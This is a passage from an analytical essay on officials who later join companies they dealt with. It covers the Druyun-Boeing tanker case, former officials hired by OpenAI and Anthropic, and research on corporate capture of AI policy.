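Darleen Druyun was the United States Air Force's top career procurement official from 1993 until she retired in November 2002. She later admitted in court that she had favoured Boeing because it had hired her relatives and she wanted to work there.

In 2000 Druyun asked Boeing's chief financial officer, Michael Sears, to help find jobs for her daughter and her daughter's boyfriend. Boeing hired the boyfriend in September and the daughter in November, in a position it had created for her. Branstetter (2005), in *Darleen Druyun*, adds that when the daughter later feared losing her job for poor performance, Druyun asked a senior Boeing executive to prevent it.

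Druyun's own job talks are unusually well documented because Sears, when he pleaded guilty, agreed to a detailed statement of facts that the U.S. Department of Justice (2004) published. In the summer of 2002, she was overseeing negotiations to lease 100 aerial refuelling tankers from Boeing in a deal worth about $20 billion. In August she told Sears that she was thinking of retiring but could not discuss a job until she had finished certain Boeing business.

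Her daughter then wrote to Sears on Boeing's internal e-mail system. She told him that her mother was "officially available" and was talking to Lockheed Martin, Boeing's main competitor. Two days later, she sent a list of what her mother wanted in a job and explained that her mother could not talk to him yet because of the tanker lease.

Druyun had followed the rules with Lockheed, formally withdrawing from all matters involving the company in August before verbally accepting a job there on 16 October. The next day she met Sears alone in a conference room at Orlando airport. She told him that she had not withdrawn from Boeing matters and that they should not be discussing a job, but they discussed one for about half an hour. Sears told other senior executives about what he called a "non-meeting" and recommended a salary of $250,000 with a $50,000 signing bonus.

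On 22 October, Druyun attended a Pentagon meeting about the terms of the tanker lease and a fair price for the aircraft. She then turned Boeing down, partly because she had done so much work on its contracts, but Sears tried again. She withdrew from Boeing matters on 5 November, a few hours before meeting him. In January 2003 she started work as a deputy in Boeing's missile defence business.

She pleaded guilty in April 2004 to conspiring to break section 208, but insisted that she had always acted in the country's best interests. She then failed a lie-detector test required by her plea agreement, and in October she signed a new statement admitting that Boeing's favours had influenced four decisions.

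| Decision | Amount | What Druyun admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement over a clause in the contract for C-17 transport aircraft, 2000 | About $412 million | Boeing's help to her influenced the payment |
| Choice of Boeing to modernise the electronics of C-130 aircraft, 2001 | More than $4 billion | She felt indebted for her relatives' jobs, and an objective official might not have chosen Boeing |
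| Restructuring of NATO's airborne radar programme, 2002 | $100 million | Her relatives' jobs influenced the payment |
| Tanker lease, 2002 | About $20 billion | She accepted a higher price than she thought appropriate and gave Boeing what she believed was a rival's confidential pricing data |

The amounts are the values of the deals, not what the public lost. According to Jablonski's *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*, Druyun called the tanker price a "parting gift to Boeing" and also wanted to win favour with her future employer. The government later cancelled the lease.

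Boeing dismissed Druyun and Sears in November 2003. The judge sentenced Druyun to nine months in prison, followed by seven months in community confinement, and fined her $5,000 (Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, *Former US Air Force Official Sentenced After Pleading Guilty*, 2004). Sears served four months in prison. In 2006 Boeing accepted responsibility for its employees' conduct and agreed to pay $615 million (a $565 million civil settlement and a $50 million penalty). In return, the government did not prosecute the company.

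The $615 million settlement is a poor measure of what Druyun's favours were worth. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006), it also covered a separate case in which Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed documents while competing for rocket-launch contracts. The government did not publish separate amounts for the two cases.

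### What made proof possible

In the summer of 2003, reporters and members of Congress began asking why Boeing had hired Druyun, the official who negotiated its tanker deal. Without those questions, investigators might never have heard of the Orlando meeting. Boeing brought in outside lawyers to investigate, and on 4 July Druyun e-mailed Sears the account she planned to give them. It left out the Orlando meeting and dated their first job discussion to 5 November, after her withdrawal, and Sears replied that this was exactly how he remembered it.

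Sears had left written evidence that disproved their story. When Boeing's lawyers interviewed him in October, he did not mention the meeting until they showed him his calendar and his e-mail about it. These records established the job talks, and other records showed that Druyun had still been working on the tanker lease, which was almost all that prosecutors needed under section 208.

The favours were much harder to establish. The evidence that Druyun had favoured Boeing came mainly from her admissions, which she made only after failing the lie-detector test. She also had a strong reason to cooperate, because her original plea agreement protected her daughter from prosecution, as the Los Angeles Times' *Jail Term Is Seen for Druyun* (2004) reported.

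Boeing's competitors learned of her bias from those admissions, more than three years after losing the C-130 contract. They complained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and hears disputes over contracts. The Air Force still said there was no evidence she had influenced the people who scored the bids.

GAO's *Lockheed Martin Aeronautics Company; L-3 Communications Integrated Systems L.P* (2005) describes two briefings documented in the files. At one, the evaluators had rated part of Boeing's bid green, meaning acceptable. Druyun told them she was not convinced it wasn't blue, meaning exceptional, and they later raised the rating to blue. At the other, she told them to merge four separate strengths of Lockheed's bid into one.

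Some of the record may be missing. Gordon (2005), a senior GAO lawyer, told a Senate subcommittee in *Air Force Procurement* that the contracting officer had e-mailed almost everyone involved in choosing the winner, telling them to delete any comments in which evaluators or advisers had suggested ratings. The officer explained that a rating that didn't match the suggestion would be "protest fodder". Gordon also described a competition for a small bomb in which the Air Force dropped most of the requirements for hitting moving targets, an area where Lockheed had been strong and Boeing weak. Druyun was closely involved in the process that led to the change, and Boeing won the competition.

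GAO upheld the complaints in both cases. Once an official has admitted bias and played a significant part in a decision, GAO requires the agency to show that the bias did no harm, and the Air Force could not do so. But GAO could not tell which company should have won the C-130 contract. The cost of these favours to the public is also unknown. The Justice Department would have had to prove the government's losses, and McNulty told the Senate in 2006 that Druyun's admissions were not enough to establish any direct or specific loss (*Statement of Deputy Attorney General Paul J. McNulty*).

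### Three cases in which nobody proved an exchange

In the cases of Gerhard Schröder, Meredith Attwell Baker and Billy Tauzin, the official decision and the later job are both public, but no court or official inquiry has found that the job was payment for the decision.

Gerhard Schröder, Germany's chancellor from 1998 to 2005, supported a gas pipeline from Russia under the Baltic Sea, later called Nord Stream. On 8 September 2005, ten days before a federal election, he and Vladimir Putin were present when Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, and the German companies BASF and E.ON signed an agreement to build it. On 24 October, when he had lost his majority but was still in office, a committee of officials approved a state guarantee for a loan of about €1 billion to Gazprom. He left office on 22 November. On 9 December it emerged that he would chair the pipeline company's shareholders'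 committee, for a reported €250,000 a year.

Schröder said that he knew nothing about the guarantee, and Gazprom did not use it. He told The New York Times in 2022 that Putin telephoned him with the offer 17 days after he left office. He has defended the pipeline as good for Europe's energy supply. His successor, Angela Merkel, also supported it, so the policy can be explained without a private motive, but the public record does not rule out that he expected such an offer while he was chancellor.

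Carpenter and Moss use the case of Baker, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to illustrate the difference between suspicion and proof. On 18 January 2011, she was in the majority when the FCC voted four to one to approve the cable company Comcast's takeover of the broadcaster NBCUniversal. Less than four months later, on 11 May, Comcast announced that she would become NBCUniversal's senior vice-president for government affairs. The company did not publish her pay.

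Baker said that nobody from Comcast or NBCUniversal had approached her about a job before mid-April, and that she had not voted on any FCC matter since the job discussions began. If that is true, she did what section 208 requires, which Druyun had failed to do. The merger would have passed without Baker's vote, and three colleagues who voted the same way stayed at the FCC for at least two more years. She may still have hoped for an industry job when she voted, but her vote is hardly evidence that she did.

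Tauzin chaired the House committee that oversaw much of American health policy and was one of the main negotiators of the 2003 law that added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The law barred the government from negotiating prices with drug companies on Medicare's behalf. President Bush signed it on 8 December 2003. By January 2004, newspapers were reporting that the drug industry's trade group, PhRMA, wanted to hire Tauzin. PhRMA announced in December 2004 that he would become its president, and he started the next month. His reported pay was about $2 million a year at first and reached $11.6 million in 2010, the year he left.

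Tauzin denied that the job was a reward. He said that a new drug had saved his life when he was treated for cancer in 2004, and that this made him want to work for the industry. His illness could explain why he accepted, but not why PhRMA had wanted him months earlier. PhRMA may simply have wanted him because few people knew the new law or Congress better. Similar limits on price negotiation had appeared in earlier bills from both parties. Section 208 does not apply to members of Congress, so Tauzin would not have violated it even if he had discussed a job during the drafting of the law.

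### What cases show about favours, and why they cannot count them

Druyun's case shows that a company can have good reasons to hire an official who has also done it favours. Boeing's executives were impressed by her talent and experience and did not want Lockheed to get her. Lockheed wanted her too, although she had stopped handling its contracts. Either job would have fitted the hypothesis that companies hire officials for their knowledge, and a researcher with only career records could not have told the two apart.

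The case also suggests that gratitude and hopes of a job can work together. Druyun helped Boeing on the C-130 contract because she felt indebted for her relatives' jobs, much as participants in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment favoured whoever had given them a gift. On the tanker deal, she was also thinking of her own job prospects. The crime she and Sears admitted concerned their job talks, and neither admitted to trading the job for a higher price. If she had waited until she retired to speak to Boeing, she could have agreed to the same price for the same reason without a secret meeting that investigators could find.

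Investigators are most likely to catch officials who negotiate for a future post too early and write about it. An official who relies on an unspoken understanding leaves no calendar entry or e-mail. Proven cases also reveal little about the total number of exchanges of favours for later posts, because nobody knows what share comes to light. One proven case would suggest about 20 exchanges if one in 20 is discovered, or about 1,000 if only one in 1,000 is.

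Unproven cases have a different problem, because journalists and campaigners choose the most striking ones. A favourable decision followed by a job is also common by chance. Suppose a commissioner votes on ten matters affecting a large company, with an even chance of supporting it each time. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that she supports it at least once, so if it later hires her, a critic will almost certainly find a favourable vote to point to.

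To learn whether such favours lead to jobs, a researcher would also have to count the officials who helped a company and were never hired, and those it hired after they ruled against it. These officials rarely make the news. Tabakovic and Wollmann could include them because the patent office records every examiner's decisions, whether or not anyone suspects the examiner of wrongdoing.

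## Former officials and AI companies: the record so far

Nobody has assembled a record of AI policy decisions like the patent office's, so no data link particular official decisions to later jobs at AI companies. The public can see mostly just the appointments. No court or official inquiry has found that any appointment described here was payment for a favour.

### Ten appointments at OpenAI and Anthropic

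The table lists ten prominent cases of people with government experience joining OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies have hired many other former officials.

| Person | Public office | Company role | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the National Security Agency and head of US Cyber Command, until February 2024 | OpenAI board member, June 2024 | 4 months |
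| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister, until July 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic, October 2025 | 15 months |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Sunak's chief of staff | Head of external affairs at Anthropic | Under 2 years |
| George Osborne | British chancellor, until July 2016 | Head of OpenAI's partnerships with governments, December 2025 | 9 years |
| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff, until January 2021 | Anthropic board member, February 2026 | 5 years |
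| Dean Ball | Senior White House adviser on AI, until summer 2025 | Head of policy team at OpenAI, July 2026 | About 11 months |
| Paul Christiano | Senior adviser at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still in post when appointed | OpenAI Foundation board member, September 2026 | None |
| Sihao Huang | Head of the AI team at the White House science office | Head of frontier compute strategy at Anthropic, September 2026 | Unclear |
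| Thomas Lind | AI policy at the Office of the National Cyber Director, still there in June 2026 | National security policy at OpenAI, by October 2026 | Under 4 months |
| Dan Driscoll | Army Secretary, until September 2026 | Senior counsellor at OpenAI, November 2026 | 2 months |

The dates make it very unlikely that Liddell and Osborne were being repaid for favours they did in office. Liddell left the White House in January 2021, the year Anthropic was founded. When Osborne left the Treasury, OpenAI was a seven-month-old non-profit laboratory. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, as an example of the revolving door, but a repaid favour is also very unlikely in his case. He became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral, which was founded the year after he left office.

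Former officials may bring useful contacts. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) quotes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who said the company wanted Liddell's judgement and his experience of technology, public service and governance. The article also reports that Anthropic was increasing its lobbying at the time. Liddell had been a senior executive at Microsoft and General Motors, so he would be a plausible director of a large technology company even without his years in the White House.

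Nakasone's appointment has an equally ordinary explanation. He retired in February 2024, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board*. OpenAI (2024) said it chose him for his knowledge of cybersecurity, and he joined the board's safety and security committee. OpenAI has to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anybody who steals them can run the model. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, November 2026) describes further hiring of this kind. Former intelligence officials know how foreign spies work, which fits the knowledge hypothesis well, but they also know the people who buy software for the agencies they left.

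### The most recent departures

Driscoll resigned as Army Secretary in September 2026 after 18 months. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that he would fill a new post. He would advise on how AI can strengthen national security and cybersecurity, especially among American allies, and explain to OpenAI's staff what security institutions need. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Driscoll had promoted cheap battlefield drones, less red tape for drone contractors and a switch from custom-built to commercial software.

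The software policy could benefit any other company that sells off-the-shelf software as much as OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of a favour to OpenAI. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI was hiring prominent officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business with agencies. That would be a reason to hire Driscoll regardless of what he had decided in office. The American limits on contact with a former agency would not stop him from advising the company behind the scenes.

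Dean Ball was a main author of the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. He left government soon afterwards for a think tank. On 18 June 2026, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) broke the news of his move to the company. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that his new team, Strategic Futures, would study the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and the relationship between AI companies, governments and society.

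The plan he helped to write called for fewer regulations and faster permits for data centres, which suited the whole industry. If OpenAI had wanted to reward him for it, it would have paid for a benefit its competitors shared. A company has little reason to do that unless it expects the reward to influence officials whose decisions affect it in particular.

Lind and Huang worked on subjects where such decisions arise. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Lind, a senior adviser to the National Cyber Director, planned to leave. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (Cailian Press) reported in *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026) that by early October he was working on cybersecurity and strategic risk at OpenAI. Huang coordinated national security, science and semiconductor policy at the White House before joining Anthropic to work on computing strategy. Anthropic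 had publicly urged the government to keep strict controls on chip exports, so his knowledge of that field is obviously valuable to the company. Cailian Press counted at least two former Trump officials who had joined Anthropic in 2026 and at least three at OpenAI.

Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, links OpenAI's recruitment to both parties' growing efforts to regulate AI. A company that expects many new rules needs people who understand how officials write them, and it also has more to gain from officials who are inclined to write lenient ones.

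### Sunak, Booth-Smith and the British conditions

As prime minister, Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023 and set up a taskforce to examine frontier models. He now advises both Anthropic and Microsoft. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* reports that the committee then responsible for former ministers' jobs imposed two-year lobbying bans on him and on Booth-Smith. Such bans normally run from the last day in office, so both would have ended in July 2026, about nine months after Sunak's appointment.

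City AM accepts that companies are partly buying access but argues that this cannot explain why the jobs are becoming more senior. It suggests that Booth-Smith is valuable to Anthropic because he knows how the civil service handles AI policy and what worries officials. That knowledge is hard to separate from influence, because someone who has it can help a company answer officials' concerns well or find the argument most likely to stop a rule.

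Sunak said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a numeracy charity he founded with his wife. This makes the job much less of a financial reward, though it may still bring him status and connections.

The pay for most of these posts is secret. Neither company was publicly listed when it made the appointments, so neither had to publish its directors' pay. By De Chiara and Schwarz's reasoning, this secrecy should make the jobs a weaker inducement to officials still in government. But those officials may get some idea of the pay from well-known cases such as Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who joined Facebook in 2018. City AM reports that he accumulated shares worth over $19 million. Both AI companies are preparing to list their shares, which would reveal what they pay directors but not what they pay most advisers.

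### A government adviser on the board

In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, while still working for the government at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models, including their capabilities that affect national security. Christiano had led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems behave as intended.

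Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join the company's board as well. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement says he will be only a non-voting observer there. It describes him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and says he will take no part in CAISI's work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations.

The second condition also keeps him away from evaluations of OpenAI's competitors, where he could have an interest in a harsh result. The condition deals with the most direct conflict, but the government loses an experienced evaluator. His colleagues may also have to evaluate models from a company whose parent has him on its board. Kubic and colleagues found that the accountants they studied were more lenient towards clients of their former employers, but nobody has tested whether officials are more lenient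 towards a company connected to a colleague.

### From the industry into government

People who enter government from the industry may still have money in it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in the second Trump administration. He was a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days of work a year, until he resigned in March 2026. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile, alleges that he had hundreds of investments in AI and cryptocurrency companies that conflicted with his duties.

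While in office, Sacks co-wrote the AI Action Plan and negotiated a deal allowing the United Arab Emirates to buy 500,000 AI chips from American companies. He also helped loosen the limits on chip sales to China. The White House gave him ethics waivers, and he has denied having a conflict of interest.

A venture capitalist may sincerely believe that regulation harms new companies, and would then pursue much the same policies without owning any shares. Kwak's idea of cultural capture would cover that case. Sacks also did not treat all AI companies alike. In October 2025 he accused one of Anthropic's founders of "fearmongering" over an essay about the dangers of AI. After resigning, Sacks became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. By the Revolving Door Project's count, 12 of the council's 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant investments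 in AI.

A federal programme now helps people move between government and technology companies. The US Tech Force, launched in December 2025, aims to hire 1,000 engineers and other specialists to improve the government's AI systems. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* that OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies are partners. They can nominate their own employees and have promised to consider members for jobs after two years in the programme.

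Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, did not dismiss the risk of conflicts of interest. He told Rogelberg that the office would not, for example, put a former private-sector employee in a position to make a purchasing decision.

That safeguard concerns members' previous jobs, but their next jobs may matter as much. An engineer who joins straight from university and hopes to work for OpenAI in two years has much the same incentive as a patent examiner who hopes to join a law firm. Even if she awards no contracts, she might write technical requirements that suit one company or build a system around its model. Members have less reason to favour one company because they can apply to many competing ones. They might still favour buying from partner companies when an agency could build the system itself.

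### When an industry background costs someone the job

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department replaced Burns during his induction with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026), which summarises a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources, attributes the change to officials' concern that Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration.

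Burns had the technical knowledge the post required, but his connection to a company he would be evaluating could have made him lenient towards it. Removing him avoided that risk. But if officials objected only because the administration was quarrelling with Anthropic, their decision did not protect CAISI's independence. Other officials may have learned from it that a job at an unpopular company can damage a government career.

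The dispute over President Biden's AI advisers rests on a longer chain of connections. Jason Matheny, who held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, had founded a research centre at Georgetown University. He recruited Benjamin Buchanan from that centre under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) connects them with Anthropic as follows:

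1. The centre received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.
2. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021.
3. Buchanan helped to design restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China.
4. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the controls.

Senator Ted Cruz wrote in 2024 that large AI companies were influencing Biden's policy "from the inside". Buchanan replied to the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

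The chain does not show that a donor or company directed the policy. The government had a national security reason for the restrictions. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Such funding can still give a wealthy donor's views more weight in government, because the donor helps decide which experts have well-funded careers and are available when the White House needs staff. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

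### Over 100 former Biden officials

The Revolving Door Project has made the largest count of moves into the industry. Its first list, in early August 2026, had 98 names. A week later, its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the number of former senior staff at over 100. The group searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and were now employees or directors of AI companies. It judged their seniority by their titles and duties, and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records.

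Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) defines AI companies broadly, including chip makers, defence contractors, lobby groups, consultancies with AI clients and investment firms that prominently back AI start-ups. It attributes 22 of the officials to OpenAI, 14 to Anthropic and 9 to Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for only about a third of the total.

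The group is campaigning to keep these people out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration, particularly posts in AI policy or government purchasing. That aim influences what it counts, though it doesn't make the names wrong. The list covers one administration and one industry, so it cannot show whether former officials are more likely to join AI companies than banks or law firms. An American president fills about 4,000 political posts, and the list also includes senior staff who were not political appointees, so a hundred people could be a small share of those who left.

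Many former officials also had to find new work at the same time. The Revolving Door Project acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out officials who had planned to stay. AI companies were growing quickly then and would have hired some of these people even if nobody had expected favours.

OpenAI hired two people from the office that ran the government's semiconductor subsidies, and others from the Defense Department. Anthropic hired former staff of the National Security Council and the Department of Homeland Security. These people understand subjects on which both companies want government decisions, such as defence contracts and data centre permits. Both the knowledge hypothesis and the quid pro quo hypothesis predict this pattern.

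To tell them apart, a researcher would need to link particular export licences, contracts and model evaluations to the later careers of the officials who handled them. The government keeps much of this confidential, and there may be too few similar decisions to compare.

### Companies in conflict with the government that they recruit from

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that hiring former officials does not reliably secure favourable treatment. The company appointed Liddell on 13 February. Two weeks later it lost its role at the Defense Department because it would not let the department use its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted assurances against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026). OpenAI took over the role on the day Anthropic lost it. The Pentagon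 later declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in September.

OpenAI has also faced government pressure. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from either developer. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both developers.

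Hiring former officials can worsen a company's relations with the government. In *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*, Varnham O'Regan lists the recruitment of Biden-era Democrats among the signs that Anthropic was not trying to win over the new administration. An official's contacts lose much of their value when the other party takes office, though they may regain it after the next election.

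Some of the officials had fallen out with people in power. Driscoll left after reported clashes with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, over promotions and the scale of modernisation. OpenAI gained its new role at the Pentagon eight months before he took his job. There is no public evidence that Driscoll had any part in choosing the company, though a critic might connect the two events. The public dispute behind the change was between Anthropic and Hegseth.

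Axios notes that Ball is a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, one critic called him "at best a nuisance, and at worst irrelevant" after he joined OpenAI. When Ball proposed that the White House discourage American companies from using Chinese models, Sacks asked whether he was confessing to a strategy of regulatory capture. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have hired Ball for his friendships with these officials.

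This evidence counts against the idea that the companies have a dependable arrangement with the government. Individual officials could still do a company favours, because an administration that punishes the company still employs thousands of people who make smaller decisions about it. Friendly officials may also be more valuable to a company when the government is hostile. Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told reporters that AI companies know the administration can use purchasing, supply-chain designations and export controls against them. In her view, they learned from Anthropic's experience that good relations with the White House benefit them.

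If that account is right, government pressure leads companies to hire former officials. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in other industries, where companies were more likely to appoint well-connected directors after a run of lawsuits. Nie Duncan also suggests two reasons why officials accept the jobs. The companies may soon sell shares in some of the largest stock market listings in history, and officials who want to influence how the world governs AI may have more say inside a company than in government.

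### What researchers have measured

Studies of corporate influence over AI policy have mostly examined arguments and information, with little on jobs for former officials. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way for companies to gain influence, 13 advocacy and 10 influence over academic research. Later jobs for officials were not among the six channels they mentioned most often. The study recorded specialists' concerns in an early phase of AI regulation and did not measure how much influence companies had.

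Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, including the revolving door, lobbying, political donations and retaliation against whistleblowers. They then read 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and marked each passage that described one of the mechanisms. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*, the articles concerned four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

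The researchers found 249 instances, or about two and a half per article. The most common categories were attempts to influence public debate and "elusion of law", the paper's term for violations and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

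Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they say their study does not try to measure how much capture occurs. Its 249 instances are descriptions in the press, and several could concern the same event. Journalists covering a summit quote executives' speeches and seldom learn of private job offers, so their method will pick up far more public argument than implicit exchange. Their definition of capture is also wider than the one used here. It includes breaking copyright law, which a company may do without influencing the officials who enforce it.

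Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the comments that companies and others submit to American agencies. Anyone can comment when an agency proposes a rule or asks for information, and the agency must consider comments on a proposed rule before finalising it. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten agencies. After excluding very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, they used a language model to extract every source cited in the remaining 2,664.

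The study tested for information capture, in which companies gain control over decisions by supplying regulators with large amounts of technical material. Companies cited less evidence in their public comments than other groups did, the opposite of what would be expected if capture happened through those comments. A business comment of typical length cited about 4 sources, compared with roughly 7 for a trade association, 9 for a civil society group and 10 for a university. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

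Just over half of all commenters cited their own work at least once, so businesses were not unusual in this either. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55 per cent of these citations. Universities' own work made up 40 per cent of the research they cited, compared with 16 per cent for businesses, which contradicts Tran and colleagues' statement in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses did stand out for citing company research that had not yet gone through peer review. It made up 64 per cent of the company research they cited, against 39 per cent for universities.

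The number of citations is an imperfect measure of how much information a company gives a regulator. The most valuable facts about a frontier model may be the developer's own unpublished test results, which have no published source to cite. The researchers also left out reports that commenters had attached as supplements. Companies may leave some of the work of informing regulators to their trade associations, which cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did.

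Companies can also lobby officials directly, in conversations that would not appear among the public comments. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to the Revolving Door Project. Former officials can advise on that lobbying or, once any restriction has ended, speak to their old colleagues themselves.

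## The argument that a few powerful AI companies raise the stakes

If Hale approves the wrong satellite licence, consumers may pay more for a worse service until somebody corrects the mistake. Some writers on AI policy fear that favours to frontier AI companies could do greater and more lasting damage. The argument has five premises:

1. A few companies control the most capable AI.
2. Single official decisions, such as an approval, a contract, a liability rule or an export licence, are worth far more to these companies than to companies in most industries.
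3. Governments depend on the companies for expertise and for the AI systems they use.
4. Favours widen a company's lead, and the lead helps it to get more favours.
5. The resulting power may be hard to reverse.

Concentration, high stakes and dependence are also common in banking and defence. The claim that AI is different in kind therefore rests mainly on the idea that favours build on one another and that nobody may be able to undo the result.

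### A concentrated but unsettled industry

Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its data do not cover every chip, so the exact share is uncertain.

Only some of these companies lead in AI models. At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. An official who speeds up a data centre permit may therefore help the cloud company as much as the developer that rents the chips.

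Epoch AI also thinks most AI computing capacity probably does not go to frontier AI. It estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic probably had over 1 million. A new competitor could in principle rent some of the remaining capacity, though it would also need a lot of money and scarce researchers.

The premise that a few companies lead the market is largely right, although none has had a secure position, and business customers have moved quickly between them. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 per cent at the end of 2023 to 25 per cent by mid-2025, behind Anthropic at 32 per cent. By the same estimate, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 77 per cent. Another venture capital firm, a16z, put OpenAI first, with about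 56 per cent of business spending. The firms measured different things, and both surveys are too old to describe the market in late 2026.

### What one decision is worth

The claim that the stakes are higher is easiest to defend for liability. American courts may hold a developer responsible when a customer uses its model to harm somebody else. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which Dean Ball wrote before he joined the White House and later OpenAI, argues that a single bad ruling could disrupt the American industry for far longer than a month, at a time when "every month matters".

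Timing can make other decisions valuable too. Suppose a company earns an extra $2 billion a month while its model is better than its rivals'. An official who holds up the strongest rival's next model for three months gives the company another $6 billion, even if the rival's model eventually passes.

The speed of the industry also limits how long such a favour stays valuable. In 2025 Ball expected a capability that was then expensive to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. A three-month lead is enormously valuable only if the company can turn it into a lasting one, for example because its AI speeds up its research so much that nobody catches up.

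Many decisions help the whole industry. A liability shield, for example, would protect OpenAI's competitors too, so OpenAI would have less reason to reward the official behind it. A company has more reason to reward officials for contracts, merger approvals and individual export licences, because these can favour one company. But such decisions can be worth billions in other industries too. Druyun's tanker lease was worth about $20 billion, and a drug company can depend on one approval. Ball compares AI with railways, electricity and telecommunications, whose providers have broad protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. But he does not compare what a single decision is worth in each industry, so the claim that decisions about AI are worth far more is plausible but unproven.

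### Dependence on expertise and systems

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reports that companies such as Scale AI set or helped to set many of the safety validation standards at the British and American AI safety institutes. Scale AI evaluates models and also sells services to their developers. An agency that cannot design its own tests must rely on outsiders, and most of the people who can design them work in the industry.

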